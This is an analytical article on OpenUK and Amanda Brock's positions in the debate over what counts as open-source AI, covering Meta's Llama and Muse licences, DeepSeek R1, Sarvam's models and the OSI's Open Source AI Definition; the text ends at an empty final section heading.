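# OpenUK and the debate over defining open-source AI

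## OpenUK, Amanda Brock and the meaning of open source

OpenUK is a British non-profit company that promotes open technology, by which it means software, hardware, data, standards and AI that outsiders may use and build on. It disagrees with both of the best-known parties in the argument over what "open source" should mean for AI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, calls its Llama language models open source, but OpenUK says they are not, because the Llama licence restricts who may use the models and for what. The other party is the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US non-profit founded in 1998 that maintains the accepted definition of open source software. It published a separate definition of open-source AI in October 2024, which OpenUK's chief executive, Amanda Brock, thinks was a mistake. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) repeats both judgements: Llama 2 was "never open source",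 and the OSI's AI definition "did not gain support". Yet OpenUK was Meta's partner at the launch of Llama 2, and Brock once sat on the OSI's board.

### OpenUK and its funding

OpenUK was incorporated on 16 February 2018, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for OPENUK (11209475)*. It is a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for British non-profits, and has guarantors instead of shareholders. Its name omits "Limited", which the law allows only for companies that rule out dividends. The founding directors were Martin Callinan and Stuart Mackintosh. Companies House records that Brock joined the board on 22 February 2019.

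The organisation divides its work into three pillars: community, legal and policy, and learning. The community work consists of awards, meet-ups and State of Open Con, a conference that began in 2023. OpenUK relies on volunteers for its legal and policy work. They respond to proposed legislation and serve on advisory boards on subjects from AI to quantum computing. The learning work ranges from children's coding camps to training for company founders.

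OpenUK calls itself "not a pay to play organisation" and has no corporate members. Its money comes from sponsorship, grants, donations and small monthly subscriptions from individual supporters, who can vote in its board elections. Its sponsors include AI companies. OpenUK's *The Road to the AI Impact Summit* (2025) lists six general sponsors: Arm, GitHub, G-Research, Linaro, Microsoft and Red Hat. Google replaces G-Research in the list that OpenUK printed in July 2026 with an essay by Foxwell (2026), *Open Source Tools for AI*. Google and Microsoft develop AI models, GitHub belongs to Microsoft, and Red Hat belongs to IBM, which publishes its own model family.

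Meta is on neither list, but this does not entirely rule out past payments, because OpenUK credits the sponsors of its conference and of particular projects separately. OpenUK published both of its positions before Google became a general sponsor, so the dates do not suggest that Google's money shaped them. OpenUK says it does not produce "vendor funded reporting", though it does carry out commissioned research for third parties.

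In August 2025 OpenUK quietly launched a sister body, OpenHQ, during a tour of India ahead of the AI summit that Delhi hosted the following February. OpenHQ's job is to bring local open source communities together when an international policy event comes to their country. Brock runs both organisations. (FOSS Force's *From Brussels to Bengaluru* (2025) misnames the newer one "OpenHW" and describes it as focused on silicon.)

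### Brock's career and her seat at the OSI

Brock wrote in *Amanda Brock*, her candidate statement for the OSI board, that she had worked as a solicitor for 25 years, including five as general counsel of Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system. She joined Canonical in early 2008 on a three-month contract and stayed because she "really got into open source", she told Bressers (2026) in *Sovereignty, policy, and OpenUK with Amanda Brock*. She also edited *Open Source Law, Policy and Practice*, a textbook that Oxford University Press published in 2022.

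That spring she stood for one of two OSI board seats elected by individual members. According to the Open Source Initiative's *2022 OSI Board Election Results* (2022), Brock and Josh Berkus each received 37 of the 164 first-choice votes, and both passed the winning threshold of 55 in the seventh round of counting. One voter had asked why the head of an OSI affiliate should take a seat meant for individuals. Brock answered that directors must act in the interest of the organisation whose board they sit on.

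Brock's platform was to defend the existing definition of open source software. She warned that mobile network companies wanted to change the meaning of open source to protect their patent royalties. She has since made a similar point about AI, arguing that any new definition will undermine the old one unless it is written with great care.

The Open Source Initiative's archived page *OSI Board of Directors* lists Amanda Brock's board term as 1 April 2022 to 31 March 2024. The organisation's later listing, *Seat type*, gives the dates as April 2022 to July 2023, so she left about eight months early. Neither page gives a reason.

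### What the Open Source Definition requires

Brock wanted to protect the Open Source Definition (OSD), a ten-point test that the OSI uses to approve or reject software licences. Four of its points matter for the dispute over AI.

Under Point 1, on free redistribution, a licence may not stop people from selling the software or giving it away as part of a larger collection, or charge them a royalty for doing so. Point 2 requires that the source code, which is the text programmers write rather than the compiled file a computer runs, come with the program or be easy to obtain. It must be in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. Point 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and Point 6 against fields of endeavour. Under Point 6, for example, a licence may not prohibit using a program commercially or in genetic research.

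Brock often combines the last two in one phrase, such as "enabling anyone to use code for any purpose" in Techzine's *State of Open Con 2025* (2025). In her view, point 5 binds the licence but does not oblige a project to accept everybody's contributions. Foxwell makes the same distinction for AI-written code. The people who run a project may reject it, and the programmer who submitted it may copy the project and continue separately.

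The MIT License, one of the most common software licences, passes the test because it excludes no user or use and requires no royalty. It lets anyone who obtains a copy use, change, publish and sell the software. The only condition is that every copy must include the copyright notice and the licence text.

Adding one sentence to an open-source licence can disqualify it. The programmer Douglas Crockford released some of his code under the JSON licence, which repeats the MIT text and adds that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". However benign, that sentence restricts the purposes the software can be used for, so the licence fails point 6 of the Open Source Definition, and a licence must meet every point to qualify.

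A licence's wording alone cannot satisfy point 2, though. If a company attached the MIT License to a program but published only the compiled file, it would be using an approved licence without releasing open source software. We therefore have to check both what the licence permits and whether the source code is what has been released under it.

### Why AI models fit the test badly

Checking ordinary software for source code is simple because everyone agrees on what the source is. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) point out in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* that an AI system also contains weights, which are themselves the product of code and data. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine what it outputs. A developer writes a training program and runs it over a very large collection of text or images to produce a file of weights.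 A different program then loads that file and runs the model, a step known as inference.

Different rights cover these parts, and a developer can open or withhold each one separately.

| Part | What it is | Right that usually covers it | How a developer can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | The program that sets the weights | Copyright, as software | A software licence such as MIT |
| Inference code | The program that runs the finished model | Copyright, as software | A software licence such as MIT |
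| Architecture | The design: the types and sizes of layers and how they connect | No copyright in the design itself; copyright in code that implements it; occasionally a patent | Publishing a full description, with a patent licence if needed |
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Unsettled: copyright normally needs a human author, and a machine calculates these | A downloadable file, under a software licence or custom terms |
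| Training data | The text, images or other material the model learned from | Copyright of many outside authors; in the EU and UK, sometimes a database right; privacy law for personal data | A data licence, where the developer has the rights to grant one |
| Documentation | Papers, manuals and descriptions of the training | Copyright, as text | A Creative Commons or similar licence |

The weights and the training data are the hardest parts to license. A licence gives permission under an existing right, such as copyright. If no copyright exists in a set of weights, the restrictions in their licence bind users only by contract, when they accept the terms. A developer that trained a model on millions of web pages does not own those pages, so it cannot pass them on under its own licence, even if the training was lawful.

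It is also unclear which part of a model should count as the source. One can argue for the weights, because people usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples, and for that they need the weights but none of the original data. But nobody can learn how a model was made by reading its weights. A researcher who wants to know whether a medical textbook was in the training set, or to remove it and train the model again, needs the data and the training code. Paris and colleagues hold that code and weights without the documentation and training data do not secure the freedoms to use, study, modify and share. Point 2 of the OSD presupposes a single preferred form, but which form is preferable depends on the kind of change the user has in mind.

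DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, shows that a developer can release some parts of a model without the others. DeepSeek put the weights under the MIT License and kept the training data to itself. OpenUK therefore classes R1 as "open weight", the usual term for a model whose weights anyone can download and reuse, whether or not the developer also releases the data and code. DeepSeek documented R1 well enough to help Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, attempt an open reconstruction. Hugging Face started the project within days and released its datasets and models over the next months, although OpenUK writes that it built the reconstruction within days.

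Llama 2 is open-weight too, but its licence restricts who can use it and for what. R1's licence would meet points 5 and 6 and Llama 2's would not, so a user can learn from the term "open-weight" which part is available, but little about what the licence allows. Even OpenUK uses the term inconsistently. Lwin (2026), in *OpenUK Report on AI Openness at the Delhi Impact Summit 2026*, complained that models launched in Delhi as open source came with non-commercial licences and were "not open source or even open weights", which makes the licence part of what "open weights" means.

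In *The Commons we have not (yet) created*, a contribution to OpenUK's July 2026 report, Stasenko (2026) doubts that open weights secure much. She compares them with software under the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms. "There is no GPL for weights," she writes, arguing that a company can withdraw a model tomorrow if the data and training code stay closed. Taken literally, this goes too far, because people keep the copies they have downloaded and the MIT License has no clause for recalling them. But a company can withhold the next version, as Alibaba has done. OpenUK reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models remain open, while the company serves the newer 3.7 generation through its own cloud. Users with only the older weights can keep adapting them but cannot repeat the training that produced them.

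### "Shades of openness"

Brock responds by judging the components of AI separately and leaving AI as a whole undefined. In OpenUK's 2025 report, she writes that software, weights, models and data may need their own definitions, but that AI is a sector, like cloud computing or mobile, and arguably the wrong thing to define. OpenUK works on the basis that "there are shades of openness", any of which may be useful in the right circumstances.

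On 18 July 2023, OpenUK (2023) welcomed Llama 2 with the unanimous support of its board, but warned that the licence would not meet the Open Source Definition (OSD) and that nobody should officially describe the model as open source. It called the release "open innovation". In *For AI, Meta's release of Llama 2 is a game changer*, Brock went on to ask for the "recipe" and the training data, which Meta had withheld. A year later, when *Nature* covered a ranking of supposedly open models, she called the ranking's sliding scale "useful and practical" (Lwin, 2024, *Nature reports Not all 'open source' AI models are actually open*).

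Her favourite example of the good a partly open release can do is DeepSeek's R1. She writes that DeepSeek made it by distilling Llama (training a model on Llama's outputs), and that R1 would not exist without Llama 2. In fact, DeepSeek trained R1 from its own base model, DeepSeek-V3, and the distillation it described went the other way, from R1 into smaller Llama and Qwen models. DeepSeek's first language model did largely follow Llama's architecture, but anyone can copy a published design, whatever the licence on the weights. The smaller Llama models are better evidence for her case, since Meta made them possible by letting other people download Llama's weights.

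OpenUK is stricter about the term "open source". In its July 2026 report, any restriction on who may use a technology, or for what purpose, disqualifies it unless the law imposes that restriction. OpenUK sometimes uses the term more loosely itself. The same report states that "China now leads open source AI" and then lists R1, Qwen and Kimi, which it elsewhere calls open-weight. Brock applies the rule strictly to others, including governments as well as companies. In her view, a state that funded an AI model and wrote geopolitical limits into its licence would be guilty of openwashing, which means calling something open source when its terms disqualify it.

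## Llama's licence and the charge of openwashing

Most people who download a Llama model can do almost anything they like with it. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) begins by granting a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, change and distribute the model, and people who modify it own their modifications. Later clauses restrict some of these rights, and the charge of openwashing rests on those clauses. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the release of Llama 2 in July 2023 with the words "Open source drives innovation", as Fortune (2023) reported. But Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives no yes or no answer to its own question of whether Llama models are open source, and instead describes "a bespoke commercial license".

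### The restrictions, clause by clause

| Clause | Llama versions | Effect | OSD point it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| User threshold | Llama 2 onwards | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the release date need Meta's permission | 5 (persons or groups) |
| Ban on improving other models | Llama 2 and 3 | Nobody may use Llama or its outputs to improve another language model | 6 (fields of endeavour) |
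| Naming rule | Llama 3.1 onwards | A model trained on Llama's outputs must have a name that starts with "Llama" | Probably none |
| Acceptable use policy | Llama 2 onwards | Users must avoid a list of forbidden uses | 6 |
| EU exclusion | Multimodal models from Llama 3.2 onwards | People and companies based in the EU get no licence | 5 |

The licence's user threshold applies only to the calendar month before Meta released the version in question, which for Llama 2 was June 2023. The count includes users of everything the company and its affiliates offer, whether or not those products run on Llama. So a start-up that builds an app on Llama 2 and later reaches a billion users needs nothing further from Meta. A company that was already over the threshold in June 2023 cannot use Llama 2, even for an internal experiment, without Meta's permission, which Meta may refuse for any reason. Each new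 version has its own date, so the start-up would have to count again before moving to a later Llama. In practice the clause shuts out a few very large companies, and Fortune read it as a way to lock out rivals.

The rule on outputs has changed more than the others. In the Llama 2 licence, Meta forbade anyone to use the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model". Meta kept the ban for Llama 3, then replaced it with the naming rule in Llama 3.1. If a company uses Llama 3.1 to write texts, trains its own model on them from scratch and releases that model, it must start the model's name with "Llama", although the model contains none of Llama's weights. The licence would fail the OSD even without this odd requirement, which excludes no user or purpose, and the OSD permits conditions about attribution.

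The acceptable use policy is part of the licence, so anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the licence. Meta may then terminate the agreement, and the user has to delete the model. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* first prohibits uses that violate the law or other people's rights, but the policies also forbid some legal uses. Meta gives the example of an electric company that may not use Llama to help manage Burlington's grid, whatever government certificates it holds.

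The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has concerns about even a clause that tells users to obey the law. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, its reply to the Llama 2 launch, the OSI asks what happens when laws conflict or are unjust. OpenUK accepts restrictions that the law imposes, which is compatible with the OSI's position. The law binds users whether or not the licence repeats it, but repeating it in the licence lets Meta withdraw the model over an alleged offence that no court has considered.

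The EU exclusion covers multimodal models, which take in images as well as text. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants no rights to these models to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there, though they may use products that others build with them. A company based in London or New York can therefore build a Llama 4 product with help from its staff in Paris and sell it there, but a competitor based in Paris cannot build one.

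In early 2025 the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* described the Llama 3 licences as "excluding any persons in the European Union from using the model without explanation". This was too broad, because the text-only Llama 3 models remained available in the EU. Meta had also given an explanation the previous summer, when it blamed unpredictable European regulation. The description fits Llama 4 better, since both models Meta released under that name are multimodal and EU developers can license neither.

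### OpenUK's support for Llama 2

OpenUK joined Meta's launch of Llama 2 in July 2023 because it saw large language models as the component that open developers lacked, since they could not afford to train their own. Developers had already been building on the first Llama, which had leaked earlier that year, and the new licence made such work legitimate. OpenUK's press release warned that the licence would not meet the OSD, but it also loosely described Llama 2 as "available to and usable by all".

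OpenUK also misread the user threshold. It wrote that the licence "caps out at 700 million users", and Brock said that a company would have to go back to Meta once its product passed that number. She calculated that this would affect only services used by more than 13.5 percent of everyone online. Her arithmetic is right, but the clause applies only to companies that were already over the threshold when that version of Llama was released. OpenUK overlooked those companies and instead warned successful start-ups about a renegotiation that they would face only if they outgrew the threshold and then wanted a newer Llama. It also welcomed the acceptable use policy as a possible model for regulators, although that policy is enough on its own to disqualify the licence as open source.

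Brock returned to the subject in May 2025, after the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts large open source projects, published a paper on the economic benefits of open source AI. Meta, which had sponsored the paper, said on its website that it showed what "open source AI models, like Llama" do for growth and competition. In ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper*, Brock objected that neither Meta nor the study acknowledged that Llama falls short of the term. She said Llama is not open source "whatever definition you chose to use", though she preferred the OSD. This is a little too sweeping, since Meta evidently has a looser definition in mind, but Llama does fail any definition that requires freedom to use the model for any purpose. She still called Llama a "step in the right direction".

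That November OpenUK wrote that it would "never condone open washing" and that it fully stood behind its 2023 decision. Brock recalled that the release was "carefully framed" as open innovation until its launch, tacitly admitting that this framing ended on launch day, when Zuckerberg spoke of open source.

OpenUK was consistent about the label, saying in 2023 and twice in 2025 that Llama was not open source. One can also support a release and object to its name. But a launch partner lends its reputation to whatever the company says that day, and OpenUK headed its press release with its support and put its reservation in the body. The OSI also welcomed the wider access, and it asked Meta to correct the misstatement. OpenUK could have done the same without changing its view of the release's value.

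Brock's explanations have focused mainly on the commercial restriction. It was the only defect she named to ITPro, though she said there were a number of reasons, and the only one OpenUK gave in November 2025. That emphasis might lead readers to overlook the use policy and the EU exclusion, which Meta would have to drop along with the threshold to fix the licence.

### DeepSeek R1 as the defence

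OpenUK's main evidence that it was right in 2023 is DeepSeek's R1. OpenUK says DeepSeek built R1 by distilling Llama, at 20% of the cost of earlier language models.

In fact, DeepSeek distilled R1 into Llama, not the reverse. It trained R1 by giving its base model, V3, mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and rewarding correct answers. It also trained the model on written examples, including a few thousand worked solutions at the start. DeepSeek used Llama only at the end, when it fine-tuned smaller Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced during R1's development.

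OpenUK's version would in any case make a poor defence of the Llama 2 licence, which prohibited distillation. If DeepSeek had built R1 by distilling Llama 2, it would have breached Meta's terms. The licences from Llama 3.1 onwards allow distillation, but they would have required R1's name to start with "Llama". The models that DeepSeek did derive from Llama do not strictly follow that rule, as they have names like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

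The 20% figure is hard to test because OpenUK does not name the models it compares. DeepSeek put the final training run of V3 at about 2.8 million GPU hours, or $5.6 million, and the further training that produced R1 at about $294,000. Meta reported about 30.8 million GPU hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, so V3 needed about 9% as many, on a slightly weaker chip. Neither company's figure includes the experiments before the final run, so the true ratio could be quite different. DeepSeek did make a saving, but it does not attribute that saving to Llama in its account.

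OpenUK is right about the licence. The MIT License covers R1's code and weights, and DeepSeek's repository expressly allows people to distil the model. This was a change from V3, whose weights DeepSeek had released a month earlier under its own licence, which listed forbidden uses. The smaller models that DeepSeek built on Llama still carry Meta's conditions, so R1 itself or a version based on Qwen is the better choice for a developer who wants the freedoms of the MIT License.

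### Sarvam's "open source" models

OpenUK was much harsher about an Indian company, Sarvam AI, which launched two small language models on 18 February 2026 at the AI summit in Delhi. According to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2026), the Indian government had put 220 crore rupees (about $24 million) into Sarvam and had said in 2025 that the models would be open source. Two state governments, Odisha and Tamil Nadu, signed up as anchor customers. Sarvam presented the models on stage as open source, and much of the press repeated the claim.

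The non-commercial licence required "explicit written permission from Sarvam AI" for commercial use of the models, their derivatives or even their outputs. This fails point 6 of the OSD, and OpenUK called the licence proprietary and the labelling "disingenuous at best". Sarvam had already pointed people to an open-weight release the following week. That release would answer OpenUK's complaint only if its licence dropped the permission requirement, since publishing the weights does not by itself allow businesses to use them.

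Sarvam's licence terms were far more restrictive than Meta's. They excluded every business, while Llama's threshold excludes only a handful. Sarvam had also taken public money on the understanding that the result would be open. These facts justify some of the difference in tone, but under OpenUK's own rule both companies misused the term "open source".

OpenUK also explains well why the misuse matters. A company that opens its work gains wide adoption and influence, but it also lets competitors use that work. Openwashing is an attempt to get the adoption and influence without giving competitors that access. Meta's threshold fits this description rather well, because it withholds Llama from the companies most able to compete with Meta.

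### Do restrictions on use prevent harm?

Meta defends its licence as a balance between open access and protections against misuse. Preventing misuse is a serious reason to have an acceptable use policy, since a language model can help someone write malware or run a fraud more directly than an operating system can. The policy gives Meta grounds to act against a company that does these things openly, and gives firms that host Llama a reason to turn some customers away. But preventing misuse does not explain the user threshold or the old ban on improving other models. A company with 700 million users is no more likely than a small one to commit fraud. Those two clauses protect Meta's business. The Open Source Initiative does not dispute Meta's right to do that, but it objects to Meta calling the result open source.

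The policy may not prevent much harm, because Meta has little means of enforcing it. Meta says it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model produces, so it has to learn of violations in some other way. People willing to break the law are also unlikely to obey a licence. Those most likely to comply are cautious, lawful organisations such as the electric company in Burlington.

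The Open Source Initiative (OSI) defends point 6 by arguing that nobody can tell in advance which uses will turn out to be good. Its example is Linux, an operating system kernel that now runs in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets because its licence never limited where people could use it. Meta lets researchers, government agencies and others request exceptions to its limits. In November 2024 it allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, although its policy forbids military uses. Supporters of the OSD think such exceptions make things worse, since the permitted uses then depend on whom Meta chooses to favour.

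None of this shows that Meta should have released Llama without conditions. If a model were dangerous enough, it might be sensible to keep its weights private, and a restricted licence could be a reasonable compromise for somewhat less dangerous models. The OSD doesn't prohibit such licences, but they don't qualify as open source under it.

### The Muse models

Meta's later releases look like a compromise of this kind. In 2026 it moved from Llama to a new family called Muse, whose models are open to different degrees.

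Muse Glimmer, the smallest of the models Meta has opened, has 30 billion parameters and came out on 10 August under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence with no user threshold and no list of forbidden uses. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called it "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Yet Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) greeted Meta as "the OGs of open source LLMs", as though the Llama licences had been open source all along. The distinction makes little practical difference to most of Hugging Face's users, because they have far fewer than 700 million customers and do not plan to use the models for forbidden purposes such as running an electric grid.

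Brock judged Glimmer as she had judged R1. Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, quotes her as saying that it has "a true open source licence without any commercial restrictions". Saini also reports her caveat that the model is not fully open source, because Meta released the weights but not the training data, code and other components.

Muse Spark Open, which followed on 15 October, is far larger, at 816 billion parameters. Anyone can download the weights, but Meta releases them under a new Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model for free (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin,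 2026).

Meta launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced but closed model, days before Muse Spark Open. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons the company generally keeps its most advanced technology to itself.

Muse Spark Open almost certainly fails the OSD, as Llama does, because its licence lets many developers use the model for free but does not give everyone the same terms. The openwashing charge is harder to bring this time, though, because Meta's announcement calls the model "open-weight" and never open source.

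## The Open Source AI Definition and Brock's case against it

Muse Glimmer has a standard open source licence but comes without its training data or training code, and the OSD does not make clear whether such a model is open source. The OSI tried to settle the question with its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), released on 28 October 2024. Many critics thought the OSI had set the wrong requirements, but Brock doubted that it should have written the definition at all.

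### How the OSI wrote it

The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition on the road* traces the project to Copilot, GitHub's AI programming assistant. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, saw no simple way to say what Copilot's source code was. The OSI ran podcasts and panels on the subject in 2022 and webinars in 2023. At workshops in the US and Ethiopia late that year, participants adapted the four freedoms of free software (to use, study, modify and share it) to AI.

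The OSI had planned to finish the definition in 2025. Its partners thought this was too slow because EU regulators might write their own first, so the board set a deadline of October 2024. The board also wanted examples of existing AI systems that met the definition.

The most disputed feature of the OSAID is that it does not require training datasets. In February 2024 four groups of volunteers each studied one system (Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia and OpenCV) and voted on which components people need in order to exercise the four freedoms. They rated training code, inference code, architecture and weights "required", but training datasets only "maybe required". The Open Source Initiative says in its account that it then arbitrarily set the cutoff above "maybe required" to see whether a definition without the datasets would still exclude models like Llama. The omission of datasets therefore began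 as a working hypothesis rather than a finding of the vote. Critics called the vote undemocratic and the choice of volunteers biased, though they had seven months to contest the cutoff in public before the release.

### What it requires

Under the OSAID, anyone must be free to use an AI system for any purpose without asking permission, to study and modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The release candidate, which the OSI published as the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition*, lists three things that a developer must provide to make this possible:

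- **Data information:** a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".
- **Code:** the complete source code for preparing the data and for training and running the system, under OSI-approved licences.
- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings, under OSI-approved terms. The OSI wrote "terms" because it is unclear whether weights need a licence at all.

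The final version is slightly stricter about data than the candidate, requiring a "complete" description rather than a "detailed" one, as the text quoted in Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) shows.

What a developer has to supply depends on the kind of data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes four classes:

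| Class | Meaning | Example | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may copy, change and reshare it | Openly licensed encyclopaedia articles | The data themselves |
| Public | Anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Ordinary web pages | Full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable | Others can get it, perhaps for a fee | A commercial news archive | Full details of where to get it |
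| Unshareable | The developer cannot pass it on, for reasons it can explain | Patient records | A description detailed enough for a hospital to build a dataset of the same structure from its own records |

The OSI's answers require developers to hand over open data, but the data clause itself requires only descriptions and listings. A developer who links to an open dataset therefore satisfies the clause but perhaps not the OSI's explanation of it, which matters once the link stops working.

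### Which models passed

Volunteers tested drafts of the definition on 13 AI systems in mid-2024. Five models passed: Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI; OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI; Amber and CrystalCoder, from the LLM360 project; and Google's T5. BLOOM and StarCoder2 would probably have passed with different licences, since theirs restrict use. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable legal terms, or both.

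The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has given two different verdicts on whether Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi, can meet the Open Source AI Definition. The OSI's *Explaining the concept of Data information* says Falcon fails whatever its licence, because its developer did not share data information. In its later answers to questions, the OSI says Falcon needs only a new licence.

These results are weak evidence that the test works in practice. Most volunteers could not finish their reviews because they could not find the necessary documents, and LLM360 assessed its own models. The OSI says the results are not certifications and that it will continue to approve only legal terms, as it does for software. That is usually enough for software, but for an AI system someone also has to judge whether the description of the data is complete. The OSI has not assigned that job to anyone.

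### Should developers have to release the data?

The most common objection is that the OSAID lets developers withhold their training data. The OSI had written that data information allows others to build on a system using "the same information as the original developers". A critic in the OSI forum thread *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* replied that the original developers had the data itself, rather than a description of it. The critic argued that if people need the data to study a system, a definition that guarantees the freedom to study must require the data.

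The OSI replied that such a rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of systems trained only on open data. A hospital may lawfully train a model on patient records it can't publish, and the same can be true of copyrighted texts in the EU. Some training methods never produce a dataset that could be released. In federated learning, for example, the data stay on many separate machines.

The OSI's best example is Pythia, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile, an open dataset that went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. Under a strict rule requiring open training data, one of the most transparent models might have stopped being open source that day, or remained so only in countries where sharing the Pile is legal. Developers who conceal their sources face less of this risk, so the rule would penalise those who disclose them.

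But a description of the training data may not show whether it included a particular text. The OSI also has not said how to tell whether a rebuilt system is "substantially equivalent" to the original, and testing this would be expensive for a large model.

The niche argument is also less convincing now, because the weaker data rule has produced a niche too. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk, surveyed 40 leading models with downloadable weights. Half had licences that the OSI has not approved. The other half had approved licences but lacked the full training code that the OSAID requires. RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia because they could not compete with the rest. A developer unwilling to publish its training code would not meet the OSAID under either data rule.

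### Does a yes-or-no test suit AI?

Peter Zaitsev, the founder of the database company Percona, shares the objection about data. He also told ITPro, in *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, that the OSI was taking a "one size fits all" approach when it should help to define a spectrum. In his view, a pass-or-fail test hides differences that matter to users. A model with free weights and no data fails the OSAID, and so does one that nobody outside the company can download.

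Maffulli answered that open source has always been a threshold. The Linux and BSD families of operating systems have very different licences, but both meet it. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) adds that lawmakers need a threshold because they write special rules for open source AI, and a company either qualifies for an exemption or does not. This is a good reason to have a definition, but the OSAID came too late to shape the best-known such law, the EU's AI Act, which was already in force.

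The two views are easier to combine than the argument suggests. At the start of June 2026 the G7 governments published a paper on AI openness, with the OSI as a knowledge partner. It declares that openness in AI "is not binary" and sorts systems into four tiers:

- **Open Source AI with Open Data:** everything is open, including the training data.
- **Open Source AI:** the weights and full training code are open, but the data may not be.
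- **Open Weights AI:** the weights and the code to run them have an open source licence.
- **Weights Available AI:** the weights are downloadable, but their licence restricts use.

A tiered system accommodates Zaitsev's spectrum and still lets lawmakers draw a line between two tiers. Open Future, a European think tank that supports the OSAID, had also favoured tiers in 2024. It thought the OSI's choice about data was pragmatic and its minimum for transparency valuable, but would have preferred to reserve the name "open source" for systems with open data.

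### Brock's objection to a second definition

Brock was discussing the release candidate when she spoke to ITPro in October 2024, but most of her doubts did not depend on its wording and applied equally to the final text. She questioned whether there should be a definition of open source AI, whether the OSI was the right body to write one, and whether the community wanted the OSI to maintain two definitions. She said the OSI's stated purpose was open source software, which was enough work for a small organisation, and that the new definition was splitting the community.

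The OSI had begun the project while Brock sat on its board. Maffulli (2023), in *“Open Source AI” Definition*, invited outsiders to join the drafting, and OpenUK published the essay in its own annual research. OpenUK therefore knew of the plan more than a year before the release, though publishing the essay didn't commit it to the result.

Brock doubts the OSI's competence most on data. The OSI has decades of experience with software licences but little with privacy or database law. She told FOSS Force in September 2025 that the real experts on data are mostly outside the US, in countries such as Britain, France and India. But RedMonk's *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026) found no consensus on data licences or on who should judge them.

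Brock also argues that a second definition weakens the first. Her evidence is a Meta-sponsored report that made up its own definitions of open source AI and open source software. She said this "simply wouldn't be happening" if the OSAID had not opened the question. The OSAID is unlikely to have been the cause, since Meta was already calling Llama 2 open source in July 2023, 15 months before the OSI released the OSAID. Still, a company that wants a looser definition may find it convenient that the OSI has written a new one.

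Bruce Perens, who co-founded the OSI and wrote the original OSD, raised further objections to FOSS Force. He said that openwashing was the problem before the OSAID, and that the OSI's own anniversary report showed it was still the problem a year later. He added that most AI vendors, above all Meta, do not accept the OSI's authority. Both are fair points about the definition's influence, though the OSD has not stopped openwashing either.

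Perens's main objection concerned memory. He argued that if an AI system remembers conversations, its users become contributors, and an open system would have to publish what they told it. This seems mistaken for most systems, which store conversations separately from the weights. An open source word processor also stores its users' documents separately from its code, and they don't have to be published. The objection applies only where a developer trains the model on the conversations, and the OSAID would then treat them as unshareable data.

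### Where the definition stands in late 2026

OpenUK's statement that the OSAID "did not gain support" is true of model developers but not of other organisations. The Mozilla Foundation, the Eclipse Foundation, SUSE, Nextcloud, the French government's digital directorate and OpenForum Europe, a Brussels think tank on open technology, all endorsed it at launch. Two years later, RedMonk calls adoption "minimal". The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used open models have OSI-approved licences, but concedes that this does not mean they meet the OSAID.

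Version 1.0 is still the current text. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) listed no successor on its website when its *ATO 2026* (2026) appeared on 1 December. The OSI had planned for a committee to suggest revisions every quarter. In October 2025 it promised an update on steps towards a new version, at a session advertised in All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025). A year later it was still consulting, and its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future.

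Maffulli left the OSI in October 2025, and Deborah Bryant filled in until it appointed Duane O'Brien, previously at the bank Capital One, in April 2026. The OSI's advertisement for the job included building consensus on "the next version" of the definition. In the OSI's *Hello From The New Executive Director*, O'Brien promised to continue the work in the open. FOSS Force's *Duane O’Brien Takes OSI’s Hot Seat* (2026) described a community still concerned about the OSAID, so Brock was at least right that it would divide people.

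### Judging the components separately

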